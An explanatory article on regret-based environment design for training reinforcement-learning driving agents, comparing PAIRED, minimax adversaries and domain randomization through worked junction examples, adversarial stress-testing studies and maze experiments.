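# Regret-based environment design for training driving agents

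## How driving agents are trained on generated scenarios

Regret-based environment design is a family of methods for training an agent, such as the software that drives a simulated car, on tasks picked by another program. That program tends to pick tasks on which the agent falls furthest short of what was achievable. This shortfall is called regret. The approach dates from 2020, when researchers tried it on mazes and a simulated hopping robot. Others have since applied it to racing tracks, road junctions and recorded traffic.

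Regret-based design is appealing because it should avoid scenarios in which no driver could succeed, which teach a driver little. A program that searches only for a driver's failures can end up building such scenarios. Regret instead measures how far a driver falls short of the best achievable performance, so failing an impossible scenario should not count as regret. Whether the method avoids these scenarios in practice depends on how well anyone can measure the best achievable performance.

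Driving is a natural place to test the claim because autonomous vehicles already cover several orders of magnitude more kilometres in simulation than on real roads, according to *Scenario-Based Curriculum Generation for Multi-Agent Driving* (Brunnbauer, Berducci and colleagues, 2024). A person or a program has to decide what traffic the simulated car will meet.

### One driver at one junction

Reinforcement learning is trial and error with a numerical score. For example, a car might learn to make an unprotected left turn, where no green arrow holds back oncoming traffic. At each short time step in the simulator, the driver (the program controlling the car) receives an observation and selects an action. The simulator then moves every vehicle forward and returns a single number called the reward. *Decision-making at Unsignalized Intersection for Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) sets up a left turn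 this way.

The observations given to the driving agent vary between studies. In *Uncertainty-Aware Safety-Critical Decision and Control for Autonomous Vehicles at Unsignalized Intersections* (2025), the agent observes its own car's position, velocity and heading, the states of the surrounding vehicles, the next few waypoints of the route, and a code for left, straight or right. Brunnbauer and colleagues give the agent a bird's-eye picture of the road, lane markings, route and other traffic. Their agents can act at several levels, by controlling the throttle, brake and steering, by setting a target point that a simple controller then follows, or by giving coarse driving commands.

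Researchers write the reward by hand. *Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) gives 100 for reaching the goal and deducts 50 for a collision, with further terms for smooth control, closeness to a reference line and distance to the destination. Brunnbauer and colleagues reward progress along the route and driving near a target speed. Their formula has no separate collision term, so an agent that crashes presumably loses only the progress it would have made afterward. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025), which covers work in the CARLA driving simulator, separates sparse terms, such as those for collisions, goals and timeouts, from dense ones, such as a penalty for jerky motion.

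Each episode in *Safe Deep Q-Network for Autonomous Vehicles at Unsignalized Intersection* (2021) is one attempt at a turn. It ends when the car completes the turn, hits a pedestrian or reaches the 45-second time limit.

The driver's policy, written π, is its rule for turning observations into actions, usually a neural network that gives each action a probability. The return is the total reward of one episode, with later rewards counting for less: r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ and so on, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. *A Comprehensive Comparison of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Autonomous Driving* (2026) uses γ = 0.99 and episodes of up to 80 quarter-second steps, so a reward on the last step counts for a little under half of the same reward on the first. Traffic and policies both involve chance, so the goal of training is to raise the expected return, the average over many episodes.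 The value function gives a policy's expected return from a given moment onwards. It is high when the road ahead is clear and drops when an oncoming car appears. In practice a second network learns to predict this value, and several methods use its predictions to estimate regret.

### Levels and designers

A simulator's free parameters are the features that someone must set before an episode can run. *Grounding Aleatoric Uncertainty for Unsupervised Environment Design* (2022) gives the positions of walls in a maze and the friction in a physics simulation as examples. In Brunnbauer and colleagues' junction scenario, the five free parameters are the assigned route, the number of other vehicles, the speed those vehicles aim for, whether they keep a safe distance, and whether they obey the traffic lights. A level is one fully specified training environment, with every free parameter set. The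 rules of motion and the reward function stay the same from level to level, as *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (2024) explains for a maze. *Stabilizing Unsupervised Environment Design with a Learned Adversary* (2023) compares an environment whose parameters have not yet been set to a level editor in a video game.

Levels differ a great deal in difficulty. Brunnbauer and colleagues consider it intuitive that driving straight through an empty junction is easier than turning left through reckless traffic, and measurements support part of this. *Balancing Progress and Safety* (2025) tested trained driving agents in CARLA at three junctions they had not seen in training. With the safest of three reward designs, the agents collided in 19.6% of trials at a traffic density of 0.5, 30.5% at 0.75 and 38.8% at 1.0. These results make dense traffic a reasonable stand-in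 for a hard level, but they are evidence only about difficulty.

*Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (Dennis, Jaques and colleagues, 2020) supplied the formal model, the underspecified partially observable Markov decision process. It consists of actions A, observations O, states S, a transition function, an observation function, a reward function, a discount factor γ and a new component, the set Θ of settings for the free parameters. Each setting θ turns the model into one level. "Partially observable" means that the driver may not see everything that matters, such as a cyclist behind a lorry.

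Environment design is then a rule that takes the current policy and returns a probability distribution over levels. In symbols,

Λ: Π → Δ(Θᵀ),

where Π is the set of possible policies, Δ stands for "probability distributions over", and T is the number of time steps. The exponent is there because Dennis and colleagues allow the parameters to change at every step, which would cover a pedestrian whose every movement the rule controls. For a junction whose traffic the designer fixes at the start, Λ: Π → Δ(Θ) is enough. Whatever carries out the rule is the designer, and the driver in training is the student. The two alternate: the designer supplies levels, the student practises on them, its policy changes, and the designer applies its rule to the new policy.

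### Three rules for choosing a level

Dennis and colleagues trace each of the main design rules to a principle from older work on how to choose when no one can assign probabilities to the possible outcomes.

Domain randomization draws levels at random without regard to the student. Behind it stands the principle of insufficient reason, which they credit to Laplace: with no grounds for thinking one case likelier than another, treat all cases as equally likely. A minimax adversary picks the level on which the student's expected return U(π, θ) is lowest. It corresponds to Wald's maximin principle, which judges an option by its worst outcome. A regret-maximising designer picks the level with the largest value of

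Regret(π, θ) = U(π*_θ, θ) − U(π, θ),

where π*_θ is the best possible policy for that one level, however useless it might be anywhere else. The matching principle is Savage's minimax regret: choose the option whose largest shortfall, compared with the best choice in the same circumstances, is as small as possible.

An unprotected left turn with three possible levels shows how much these rules differ. The returns are invented and range from 0 to 1.

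| Junction | Student's expected return | Best possible expected return | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| Dense traffic with one usable gap | 0.30 | 0.85 | 0.55 |
| Blocked exit | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Random choice gives each of the three junctions a third of the training, so the student spends two thirds of its time on a turn it has nearly mastered and an exit that nobody can reach. The minimax adversary picks the blocked exit because the student scores lowest there (0, compared with 0.90 on the turn and 0.30 at the dense junction). The regret designer picks the dense junction, which has the largest gap between the best achievable score and the student's (0.55, compared with 0.05 on the turn and 0 at the exit).

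The minimax adversary's choices and the regret-based designer's differ more as training goes on. Every policy scores 0 at the blocked exit, so the student can't learn there which actions are better, and the minimax adversary picks the blocked exit again in the next round. At the dense junction, the student can improve with practice. Suppose its return there rises to 0.82. Its regret then falls to 0.03, below the 0.05 at the empty junction, so the regret-based designer switches to the empty junction. *PAIRED*, a 2021 blog post by Jaques and Dennis, shows a real example from outside driving, in which a minimax adversary built a maze so that the agent could not reach the goal.

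The principles rank policies, whereas a designer ranks levels, and the two rankings correspond less closely for regret than for the other rules. To reproduce minimax regret exactly, Dennis and colleagues construct a rule that mixes the student's highest-regret level with a baseline distribution, in proportions that depend on the policy. Always sending the student to its highest-regret level would not work, because its return there also depends on the highest return possible on that level. Their practical method instead rewards the designer with an estimate of regret.

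The same paper uses two small games to show which policy each principle selects. A score of 75 or more is a success, and a score of 0 or less is a failure. In a game with two levels, one policy scores 0 on both, while another scores 100 on one and −1 on the other. Maximin compares the worst scores, 0 and −1, and selects the policy that never succeeds. In driving terms, it selects a car that stays behind the line forever because setting off would scratch it on one level. Minimax regret selects the other car, whose largest regret is 1, compared with 100 for the car that never sets off.

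Equal weighting gives a poor result in a game with five levels, each a different junction. A steady policy scores 75 on every level. Each of its five rivals scores 0 on a different level and 100 on the other four. The rivals average 80, so equal weighting selects a policy that fails at one junction in five. Minimax regret selects the steady policy, whose regret never exceeds 25.

Dennis and colleagues also prove that minimax regret selects a policy that succeeds on every level where success is possible, provided such a policy exists and returns meet two conditions. Every outcome must be clearly a success or a failure, and the gap between the worst success and the best failure must be wider than the spread of returns within either class. Under these conditions, the regret of a policy that succeeds wherever possible always stays below the gap, while any policy that fails a winnable level has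 regret at least as large as the gap. The proof assumes exact regret and a finished choice among policies, so it does not show that a neural network will reach such a policy in training.

### Unwinnable, or too hard for now

No policy can succeed in an unwinnable scenario, such as the blocked exit. In a scenario that is too hard for now, some policy could succeed but the current student cannot. A beginner might fail at the dense junction every time, for a return of 0, and still need to practise exactly that scenario. A minimax adversary cannot distinguish the two cases because it uses only the student's return, which is 0 in both. Regret can distinguish them if the best possible return is known, since it is 0.85 for the beginner at the dense junction and 0 at the blocked exit.

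Whether a driving scenario is winnable depends partly on the rules of the exercise. If the first safe gap at a junction opens after 50 seconds, an agent with a 45-second limit cannot succeed, though a patient human would get across without trouble.

The regret of an unwinnable level also depends on the reward. Jiang (2023), in *Learning Curricula in Open-Ended Worlds*, a doctoral thesis on these methods, states that the regret of an impossible task is always 0. This is true when every failure earns the same reward, as in the table above, but not always under a reward like the one in *Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*. Leaving aside discounting and the dense terms, a car that waits at the blocked exit until time runs out scores 0, and a car that rams the obstruction scores −50. A student that rams it therefore has a regret of 50 on a level nobody can win. The regret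 designer would still choose winnable junctions first as long as the student was failing them, because failing one gives a regret of at least 100, the reward for reaching the goal. After that, the blocked exit could come up for training, and arguably it should, since a car has to learn to stop for obstructions. So even with perfect information, a designer that maximises regret does not always avoid unwinnable levels.

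Calculating exact regret requires the best policy for each level, so Mead, Lacerda and colleagues (2026) call the exact objective infeasible in *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation*. Finding the best policy for a single junction is a full reinforcement learning problem, and a designer may go through thousands of junctions. Checking whether a level can be solved at all is often intractable too. Mead and colleagues instead treat a level as "approximately unsolvable" if the student has never solved it, and set its score to zero. This rule keeps levels with blocked exits out of training, but it would also keep out the dense junction until the student first got through by luck.

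Small, simple junctions are an exception. *A Comprehensive Comparison of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Autonomous Driving* describes one with five vehicles, all going straight on. The controlled car only speeds up or slows down, and the other four hold a constant velocity whatever it does. This made the traffic predictable enough to solve for a reference policy, which was collision-free in all 4,500 states examined. Traffic that reacts, yields or ignores the lights is not predictable enough for this method.

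Researchers therefore estimate the best possible return. PAIRED, the 2020 method of Dennis and colleagues, trains a second agent and uses its return as the estimate; methods based on replaying old levels use the student's own past episodes. Jiang points out that regret estimated from a second agent's return is a lower bound on true regret, because no agent can beat the best policy. This estimate can be far too low. If the second agent scores only 0.35 at the dense junction, estimated regret there falls from 0.55 to 0.05, the same as at the empty junction. If it only matches the student's 0.30, the estimate is 0, the same as for the blocked exit. Estimates can also be too high. Mead and colleagues warn that when a learned value function is used to estimate the best possible return, an overestimate can give an unsolvable level a high score. Such an error could put the blocked exit back in training.

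## Adversaries rewarded when the driver fails, up to 2020

Before anyone used regret to choose training levels, researchers often trained a second program, an adversary, against the driver. The adversary also learned by trial and error, and its reward rose when the driver failed. Much of the early work in driving used adversaries to find faults in a driver that had already been trained. That work therefore provides good evidence about which scenarios an adversary builds, but weaker evidence about what a driver would learn from them.

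### Opposite rewards

Pinto, Davidson and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, trained five simulated robots this way, none of them a car. At each time step the student moved its joints while the adversary pushed on chosen points of the robot, such as a foot. If the student's reward was r, the adversary's was −r. The two returns always sum to zero, which makes this a zero-sum game, and training looks for

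max over π of min over ν of U(π, ν),

where ν is the adversary's policy and U the student's expected return when the two meet. Training alternates. The student learns for a while against a fixed adversary, then the adversary learns against a fixed student.

Pinto and colleagues used the adversary's pushes to represent the simulator's errors, such as incorrect floor friction. Their best policy's return was higher than with ordinary training on a running robot (5,444 versus 5,093) and a two-legged walker (5,854 versus 5,418), and hardly changed on the other three tasks. The policies also performed better when mass and friction differed at test time. They capped the adversary's force, and they warn that an unreasonably strong adversary can always stop the student from succeeding.

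The reward does not discourage the adversary from blocking the driver's exit. If every failure scores the same, the adversary keeps getting the full reward for a blocked exit but gets less for a passable junction as the driver learns, so leaving a way out can only lower its reward.

A penalty for crashing changes which scenarios reward the adversary most. If a crash scores −50 and waiting scores 0, the adversary gets more reward from a junction where the driver keeps crashing than from a blocked exit where the driver sits still. But as the driver learns to prevent avoidable crashes, the adversary is left with only the unavoidable ones.

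### Pedestrians who walk into the car

Adaptive stress testing, a method first used on aircraft collision-avoidance systems, searches for the most likely way a system can fail. *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koren, Alsaif and colleagues, 2019) applied it to a car approaching a pedestrian crossing at 25 miles per hour, in a simulator that extended Automotive Driving Models. The car followed a fixed rule for keeping a safe distance from the nearest pedestrian in the road. The adversary controlled each pedestrian's acceleration and the noise in the car's measurements of the pedestrians' positions and speeds.

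The adversary received 0 for a collision. For a run without one, it received −10,000, minus 1,000 times the remaining distance between car and pedestrian. On every earlier step, it received a small penalty for choices that were unlikely under a simple model of pedestrians. This reward was not exactly the negative of a driver's return, but like that measure, it did not depend on whether the car could have avoided the collision.

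Koren and colleagues tried three starting positions and blamed the pedestrian for the collisions in two of them. In one of those two, a search method found a pedestrian who nearly stopped and then turned sharply into the car. They blamed the car in the third, because it ignored people until they had stepped off the kerb. That collision suggested a repair, which was to make the car look beyond the kerb, while the others gave the car's designers nothing to fix. The researchers picked the starting positions by hand, so two out of three is not a failure rate.

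Corso, Du and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, used a similar simulated crossing with two cars and two pedestrians. They defined a failure as the lead car coming within half a metre of a pedestrian or the other car. In all 25 failures produced by the original reward, the lead car stopped well short of the crossing and a pedestrian then came too close to it. Corso and colleagues call this unavoidable for the car. So the penalty for unlikely behaviour did not keep out unwinnable scenarios, presumably because a pedestrian can walk up to a stopped car without moving very unusually.

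Corso and colleagues tried two changes to the adversary's reward. One added a blame rule from Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a formal set of driving rules that defines a minimum safe distance based on speeds, response times and braking limits. Once two road users are too close both along and across the road, each must respond in a set way, such as braking at or above a minimum rate, and whoever fails to do so is responsible for the crash. With this change, the adversary got full credit for a collision only if the car had responded improperly for more than a chosen share of the run.

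The test used one pedestrian and sampled 1,000 action sequences from an adversary trained on each reward. Under the original reward, the car was not at fault in the most common type of collision. Under the blame rule, every collision included some improper driving, and in most, the car behaved improperly for over a quarter of the time steps.

The other change rewarded the adversary for finding failures unlike those it had already found. At the crossing with two cars, this produced 4 failures in which the lead car braked too little for a pedestrian, 6 in which the second car came too close to the first, and 15 that a pedestrian caused. With this change alone, pedestrians still caused 60% of the failures.

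I'd not treat blame and winnability as the same thing, though they overlap.

In Corso and colleagues' example of a crash that was clearly the car's fault, the car never slowed for a pedestrian because the adversary had corrupted its sensor readings. A better driver with the same readings might also have crashed. The rule also applies to the car's actions only once the situation is dangerous, so it can clear a driver who would have avoided the crash by slowing down earlier. If used to filter training levels, it would admit some unwinnable scenarios and reject some useful ones.

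### Giving the adversary its own driving to do

In *Failure-Scenario Maker for Rule-Based Agent using Multi-agent Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, 2019), the adversary drove one or two cars on the same road as a rule-based car in AirSim, a three-dimensional simulator from Microsoft. The rule-based car followed a set path along a two-lane, one-way coastal road and kept its distance from other traffic. It failed if it crashed or arrived very late.

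An adversary rewarded only for those failures simply rammed the other car. Wachi's repair was a personal reward for keeping to the path and making good time, which the adversary's car would lose by crashing. Its total reward became

personal reward + α × adversarial reward,

where α sets the weight on making the other driver fail. The results below are for one adversary car over 1,000 test episodes.

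| Adversary's reward | Rule-based car failed | Adversary's car failed |
|---|---|---|
| Own driving only | 3.4% | 2.9% |
| The other car's failure only | 98.0% | 98.0% |
| Both | 5.4% | 1.9% |
| Both, with Wachi's training aids | 78.1% | 2.8% |

When only the personal reward was added, the adversary rarely made the rule-based car fail, and a single reward at the end of each episode gave it little to learn from. Wachi therefore re-ran each failed episode with subsets of the adversary cars to find which had caused the failure, and gave more credit to moves made close to the rule-based car. Wachi also stored failed and successful episodes separately so that training still included the rare failures. With two adversary cars, the full method made the rule-based car fail in 84.5% of episodes, while the adversary cars failed in 3.2% and 3.4%.

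Wachi did not count how many of these failures a better driver could have avoided. The adversary's cars rarely failed, which rules out ramming as the main cause, but a car can force another off the road without crashing. In one example, the rule-based car hit a rock while the adversary's car hit nothing. Perhaps a better driver would have braked and stayed on the road, but the experiment did not test one.

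Adversarial traffic remains in use. *Adversarial Agent Behavior Learning in Autonomous Driving Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trains surrounding highway cars to cause failures and measures their effect by the drop in cumulative reward. This drop doesn't show whether the driver could have avoided the failure.

### Caps on strength

In *Improved Robustness and Safety for Autonomous Vehicle Control with Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, Ma, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer (2019) trained a driver against an adversary. The car had to keep or change lanes on an empty, straight, three-lane road in a two-dimensional simulator. The adversary disturbed the car's acceleration and steering by at most 20% of their maximum values.

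Even with this cap, the zero-sum game went wrong in three ways. Some drivers became too cautious to perform well. Others failed early in training and never recovered. And because the largest disturbance was almost always the adversary's best move, the adversary became predictable, and drivers learned to handle little besides that disturbance.

Ma and colleagues then gave the adversary a bonus for keeping its disturbances below a set size. Small and large disturbances impair a weak driver about equally, so early in training the bonus leads the adversary to favour small ones. As the driver improves, small disturbances stop working, and the adversary gains more from larger ones even without the bonus. The best results came from combining this bonus with fictitious self-play, in which each side trains against an average of the other's past behaviour. The driver trained this way had no collisions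 in tests with extreme random disturbances or against a newly trained adversary. Most of the other adversarially trained drivers were less safe and less efficient than one trained without an adversary.

The collision-free driver suggests that the 20% cap had left the task winnable, at least in the sense of staying on the road. Zero-sum training still did badly, so unwinnable levels are only part of the trouble with a minimax adversary. It can also keep a beginner on levels that are still too hard. Huang, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning as a Stackelberg Game via Adaptively-Regularized Adversarial Training*, later made similar complaints about over-cautious agents and unstable training, and tested a game with less strictly opposed rewards on highway merging.

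### The case for preparing for the worst

Minimax training has a real attraction for anyone who has to certify a car. Suppose that a single policy can win every scenario on a permitted list Θ. The maximin policy's worst return on the list is

v = max over π of min over θ in Θ of U(π, θ),

and no other policy has a better worst case. If winning always scores at least 75, then v is at least 75, and the car scores at least that much in every permitted scenario, however rare. This is a theoretical result, and it needs one policy that can win everywhere. A separate winning policy for each scenario is not enough, because a car may be unable to tell which scenario it is in until too late.

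Average-case training guarantees no such minimum score. In the five-junction game from Dennis and colleagues, weighting the junctions equally selects a rival that fails at one junction over the steady policy. Changing how often each junction comes up does not help, because the five rivals' expected scores still average 80, so at least one of them always beats the steady policy's 75. Maximin selects the steady policy because its worst score is 75 and every rival's is 0. Minimax regret also selects it, so regret has no advantage over maximin on a list of winnable junctions like this one.

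*Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning via Bounded Rationality Curricula* (2023) describes the maximin policy, the exact solution of the zero-sum game, as the most robust behaviour but typically difficult to find. The drivers trained by Ma and colleagues fell far short of it.

### Who draws up the list

If a sixth junction with a blocked exit is added, every policy scores 0 there. The steady policy's worst score drops from 75 to 0, the same as its rivals' and that of a car that never moves, so maximin ranks them all equally. Every policy has zero exact regret at the blocked exit, so the steady policy's largest regret is still 25 and each rival's is still 100. The minimax approach therefore needs someone to remove every unwinnable scenario beforehand, whereas regret, if anyone could measure it exactly, would be unaffected by leaving this one in.

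Drawing the list correctly is hard even at a pedestrian crossing. A car travelling at 11.1 metres per second and braking at 0.7g, the limit that Corso and colleagues assumed, needs about 9 metres to stop if it reacts instantly and about 20 metres if it reacts after one second. If the list allows a pedestrian to step out 12 metres ahead, only the instantly reacting car can stop in time. Whether a collision is avoidable also depends on the driver's earlier actions. At 5 metres per second, the instantly reacting car stops in under 2 metres, so a driver that crawls up to every crossing can avoid collisions that look unavoidable at normal speed. A minimax adversary pushes a driver towards crawling unless the reward or a time limit penalises it.

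A rule that a stationary car cannot fail would have removed the 25 failures at Corso and colleagues' crossing. A cap on strength would not have, because even a slow pedestrian can reach a stopped car. Checking each road user separately is also not enough, because two cars that each drive legally can box in a third. *Automatic Curriculum Learning for Driving Scenarios* (Abouelazm, Weinstein and colleagues, 2025) restricts vehicles and obstacles to valid road positions to keep scenarios feasible. This prevents a lorry from being placed on the pavement, but does not by itself guarantee a gap between parked lorries.

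A designer can remove every scenario that might be unwinnable, but the guaranteed minimum performance then applies only to the scenarios that remain. A removed scenario, such as the pedestrian at 12 metres, may be the one the car needed to practise. Leaving the list unrestricted is also risky. In a test on a hopping robot, Dennis and colleagues found that the student's reward fell to zero once a minimax adversary reached full strength. Explicit tests of whether a scenario was winnable came later, and before 2020 designers relied largely on hand-set limits and rules like these to decide which scenarios to allow.

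## PAIRED and the first use of regret to design environments, 2020

A hand-written limit on an adversary only works if someone knows in advance which scenarios a driver could survive. In 2020, Dennis and colleagues replaced that knowledge with a second learner. In their method, PAIRED (Protagonist Antagonist Induced Regret Environment Design), two agents attempt every level, and the designer gets a reward when one does well and the other does badly. The designer gets no reward when both score the same, as they would if the exit were blocked and every attempt scored 0.

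The 2020 evidence for PAIRED consisted of theoretical results and experiments in mazes and with a simulated hopping robot. None of the experiments involved driving.

### The training loop

Three neural networks learn together. The protagonist is the student, the driver that someone eventually hopes to use. The antagonist has the same task and the same controls, and its only purpose is to show what score a level allows. The designer sets the free parameters. At a junction, one round of training would run like this:

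1. The designer builds a level by choosing, say, the number of cars, their speeds and whether the exit is clear.
2. The protagonist attempts the level several times. The antagonist does the same in separate runs, so the two never meet on the road.
3. The training program takes the antagonist's best return and subtracts the protagonist's average return. The result is the estimated regret.
4. The designer receives the estimated regret as its reward, and its network shifts towards levels like those that scored well.
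5. Both drivers update their policies from the runs they have just made, and the designer builds another level.

The published algorithm rewards the antagonist for raising regret and the protagonist for lowering it. On any one level, this gives each agent the same aim as raising its own return, because neither can change the other's score, but it makes the learning signal noisier. Dennis and colleagues found that agents trained on the ordinary reward learned to solve longer mazes, and they suspected that variation in the other agent's score was interfering with learning. Their tests on unfamiliar mazes nevertheless used agents trained on regret. *JaxUED* (2024), a later software library for environment design research, trains both agents on the ordinary reward and uses regret only to train the designer.

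The extra agent makes training slower. *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design* (Jiang, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) reports that 250 million training steps took about 40 hours on random mazes, 50 hours with a minimax adversary and 160 hours with the PAIRED methods.

### The best run and the average run

If each driver makes M attempts, the estimate is

estimated regret = max(A₁, …, A_M) − (P₁ + … + P_M)/M,

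where the A's are the antagonist's returns and the P's are the protagonist's. Suppose each driver makes four attempts at a dense junction, where crossing scores 1 and anything else scores 0. If the antagonist crosses twice and the protagonist once, the estimate is 1 − 0.25 = 0.75. Comparing averages would give only 0.25.

Dennis and colleagues report that using the best run reduced noise and gave the designer a more accurate reward for hard but solvable levels. One successful run is also good evidence that a driver can win the level, at least with some luck.

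Luck can also distort the regret estimate. Suppose traffic is so erratic that no driver can cross more than half the time, and both drivers achieve that rate. The protagonist's true regret is 0. But the antagonist will cross at least once in four attempts with probability 15/16, so the estimate averages about 0.94 − 0.5 = 0.44. The designer would keep choosing this junction even though the protagonist could not improve there. Using the antagonist's average return instead of its best would avoid this error, apart from sampling noise, because the antagonist's expected return cannot exceed that of the best policy.

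### Why easier levels come first

Many tasks give a higher reward for finishing sooner. In the mazes used by Dennis and colleagues, an agent that reached the goal on step M, out of at most T steps, scored

1 − 0.9 × M/T,

and an agent that never reached it scored 0. With T = 250, a maze that takes 25 steps is worth 0.91, and one that takes 200 steps is worth 0.28. If the protagonist fails both mazes and the antagonist takes the shortest route through each, regret is 0.91 in the short maze and 0.28 in the long one. The designer therefore gets the most reward from the easiest maze that the protagonist still fails. Jaques and Dennis make this argument for a perfect antagonist and a protagonist that scores zero on everything.

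The designer switches mazes as the protagonist improves. Once the protagonist gets through the short maze in 100 steps, it scores 0.64 there and the regret falls to 0.27. The long maze, with a regret of 0.28, then gives the designer a slightly higher reward, even though the protagonist has not yet found the shortest route through the short maze.

A time bonus in driving would work the same way. It would give an open junction higher regret than one where even the best driver has to wait for a gap, as long as the beginner fails at both. Without a time bonus or discounting of later rewards, both junctions would have the same regret, and the designer would have no incentive to start with the easier one.

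### What holds at equilibrium

Theorem 2 in the PAIRED paper describes the protagonist's policy if training settles down. It has two assumptions. The three players must be in a Nash equilibrium, meaning that none of them can do better by changing its own behaviour while the others keep theirs. The antagonist and the designer must also be unable to raise regret by changing together. Under these assumptions, the protagonist's policy π^P satisfies

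π^P ∈ argmin over π of max over (π^A, θ) of [U(π^A, θ) − U(π, θ)],

where π^A is the antagonist's policy. In other words, the protagonist plays a minimax-regret policy.

In a short proof, Dennis and colleagues treat the antagonist and the designer as a single player that chooses both a level and a way of driving it. This player gains exactly what the protagonist loses, so the game between them is zero-sum. The conclusion then follows from the minimax theorem, a standard result about such games.

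A junction example shows why the assumption about changing together matters. Suppose both drivers have learned to wait at every junction, and the designer builds only junctions with blocked exits. A driver that set off would crash, and the designer would gain nothing by clearing an exit, because both drivers would still wait. No player can improve by changing alone, so this is a Nash equilibrium, and the protagonist never learns to cross a junction. But the designer and the antagonist could gain together if the designer cleared an exit and the antagonist drove through it, so Theorem 2 excludes this equilibrium.

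Dennis and colleagues give a weaker result for players that do not coordinate. At any Nash equilibrium, the protagonist does at least as well as the antagonist on every level. The two drivers who always wait meet this condition because they score the same on every level.

Neither result shows that training will reach an equilibrium. Dennis and colleagues acknowledge that learning with several agents may not converge, and Jiang and colleagues say the same about their own extensions of PAIRED.

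### Go or wait

Theorem 1 is the result described earlier, that minimax regret selects a policy that succeeds wherever success is possible, provided such a policy exists. If successes score between S_min and S_max, and failures score between F_min and F_max, the theorem requires

S_max − S_min < G and F_max − F_min < G,

where G = S_min − F_max is the gap between the worst success and the best failure.

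Driving rewards can easily violate the theorem's condition on failures. At a junction where a bend hides the exit, for example, a driver cannot tell whether the way through is clear or blocked, and must choose one fixed rule, always go or always wait. Crossing scores 1, waiting scores 0 and crashing scores −2. Always going succeeds wherever success is possible, so the policy required by the theorem exists. But the two failures, waiting and crashing, differ by 2, which is more than the gap of 1 between crossing and waiting.

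| Driver's rule | Regret if the exit is clear | Regret if it is blocked, crash = −2 | Regret if it is blocked, crash = −0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always go | 0 | 2 | 0.5 |
| Always wait | 1 | 0 | 0 |

If a crash scores −2, going risks a regret of 2 and waiting risks a regret of 1, so the minimax regret policy waits. It therefore fails at the clear junction, where it could have succeeded. If a crash scores −0.5, going risks a regret of only 0.5, so the policy goes. The scores for failure now differ by at most 0.5, which is less than the gap of 1 between success and failure, and the theorem holds.

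A driver that could choose at random would do better on this measure. If a crash scores −2, setting off a third of the time gives an expected regret of 2/3 at both kinds of junction. However, that driver would still crash at one in three blocked junctions, a rate few people would accept on the road.

A safety engineer may well choose waiting here. But Theorem 1 does not guarantee success when the reward makes crashes much worse than delays, which designers of driving agents often want. The reward in *Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, with 100 for reaching the goal and −50 for a collision, does satisfy the theorem's condition if only those two terms count and waiting scores 0, but discounting can change that. With a discount factor of 0.99, a success on the 80th step is worth about 45, while an immediate crash still scores −50.

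The maze reward also violates the condition. Before discounting, failures score 0 and successes range from 0.1 to almost 1, so the spread among successes is almost 0.9, while the gap between failure and the lowest success is only 0.1. Theorem 1 therefore does not cover the paper's own maze experiments, because of the same time bonus that puts easier levels first. A smaller bonus could meet the condition and still favour short mazes. For example, without discounting, a reward of 1 − 0.4 × M/T would keep every success at 0.6 or above.

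A driver that crashes at the blocked junction has positive regret, as does one that rams the obstruction described earlier. A driver that always goes has a regret of 2 at the blocked junction and 0 at the clear one, so a designer that maximises regret would send it to the blocked junction. Once the driver learns to wait there, its regret falls to 0 and the designer gains nothing more by choosing that level.

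A minimax adversary would keep choosing the blocked junction even if the driver could see round the bend and made the right choice at both junctions, because the driver would still score lowest there.

### Mazes built by three designers

Dennis and colleagues compared PAIRED with a minimax adversary and with domain randomization in 15-by-15 grid mazes. The designer placed the agent, the goal and up to 50 wall blocks. The agent saw only a 5-by-5 patch of squares and the direction it was facing. For the minimax adversary, the researchers kept the same kind of designer and protagonist, removed the antagonist, and rewarded the designer for lowering the protagonist's average return. They trained each method five times, each time with a different random seed.

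During training, the shortest route to the goal kept getting longer only in the mazes that PAIRED built. The PAIRED protagonist also learned to solve mazes with longer routes than the other agents could manage. Agents trained against the minimax adversary solved mazes with routes about as long as those solved by agents trained on random mazes. An unsolvable maze counts as having a route of length zero, so a low average length could come from impossible mazes or from easy ones, and is therefore indirect evidence of how often each designer blocked the goal.

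The researchers then tested the agents, without further training, on human-designed mazes, with ten attempts per seed. Two of the hardest were Labyrinth, a spiral, and Maze, a branching layout in which the agent has to back out of dead ends.

| Training method | Labyrinth solved | Maze solved |
|---|---|---|
| PAIRED | 40% | 18% |
| Minimax adversary | 10% | 0% |
| Domain randomization | 0% | 0% |

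Each method's fifty attempts per maze came from only five trained agents. The minimax adversary's 10% success rate is five successes, which could all have come from one agent.

The result of the comparison with domain randomization depended on how many blocks the mazes could contain. Jiang and colleagues point out that the random mazes in the 2020 experiment were limited to 25 blocks. When they gave both methods 50 blocks, PAIRED did worse than domain randomization, because random mazes with that many blocks had enough structure to train a capable agent.

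They also ran all the methods with 25 blocks, using ten seeds and 250 million training steps. Averaged over eight test mazes, the agents' returns were 0.4 with domain randomization, 0.2 with PAIRED and 0.0 with the minimax adversary. PAIRED's agents averaged 0.3 on Labyrinth and 0.0 on Maze. Dennis and colleagues had trained for about 3 billion steps, so the new runs do not directly replicate theirs. PAIRED beat the minimax adversary in both studies, but it beat domain randomization only in the original one.

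PAIRED's designer is itself hard to train, which probably explains much of this. It must place every wall before it receives any reward, and the two agents that determine the reward keep changing. *Stabilizing Unsupervised Environment Design with a Learned Adversary* reports that the designer often settled too early on a narrow range of mazes. The protagonist can also fall behind the antagonist and never catch up, as happened on racing tracks.

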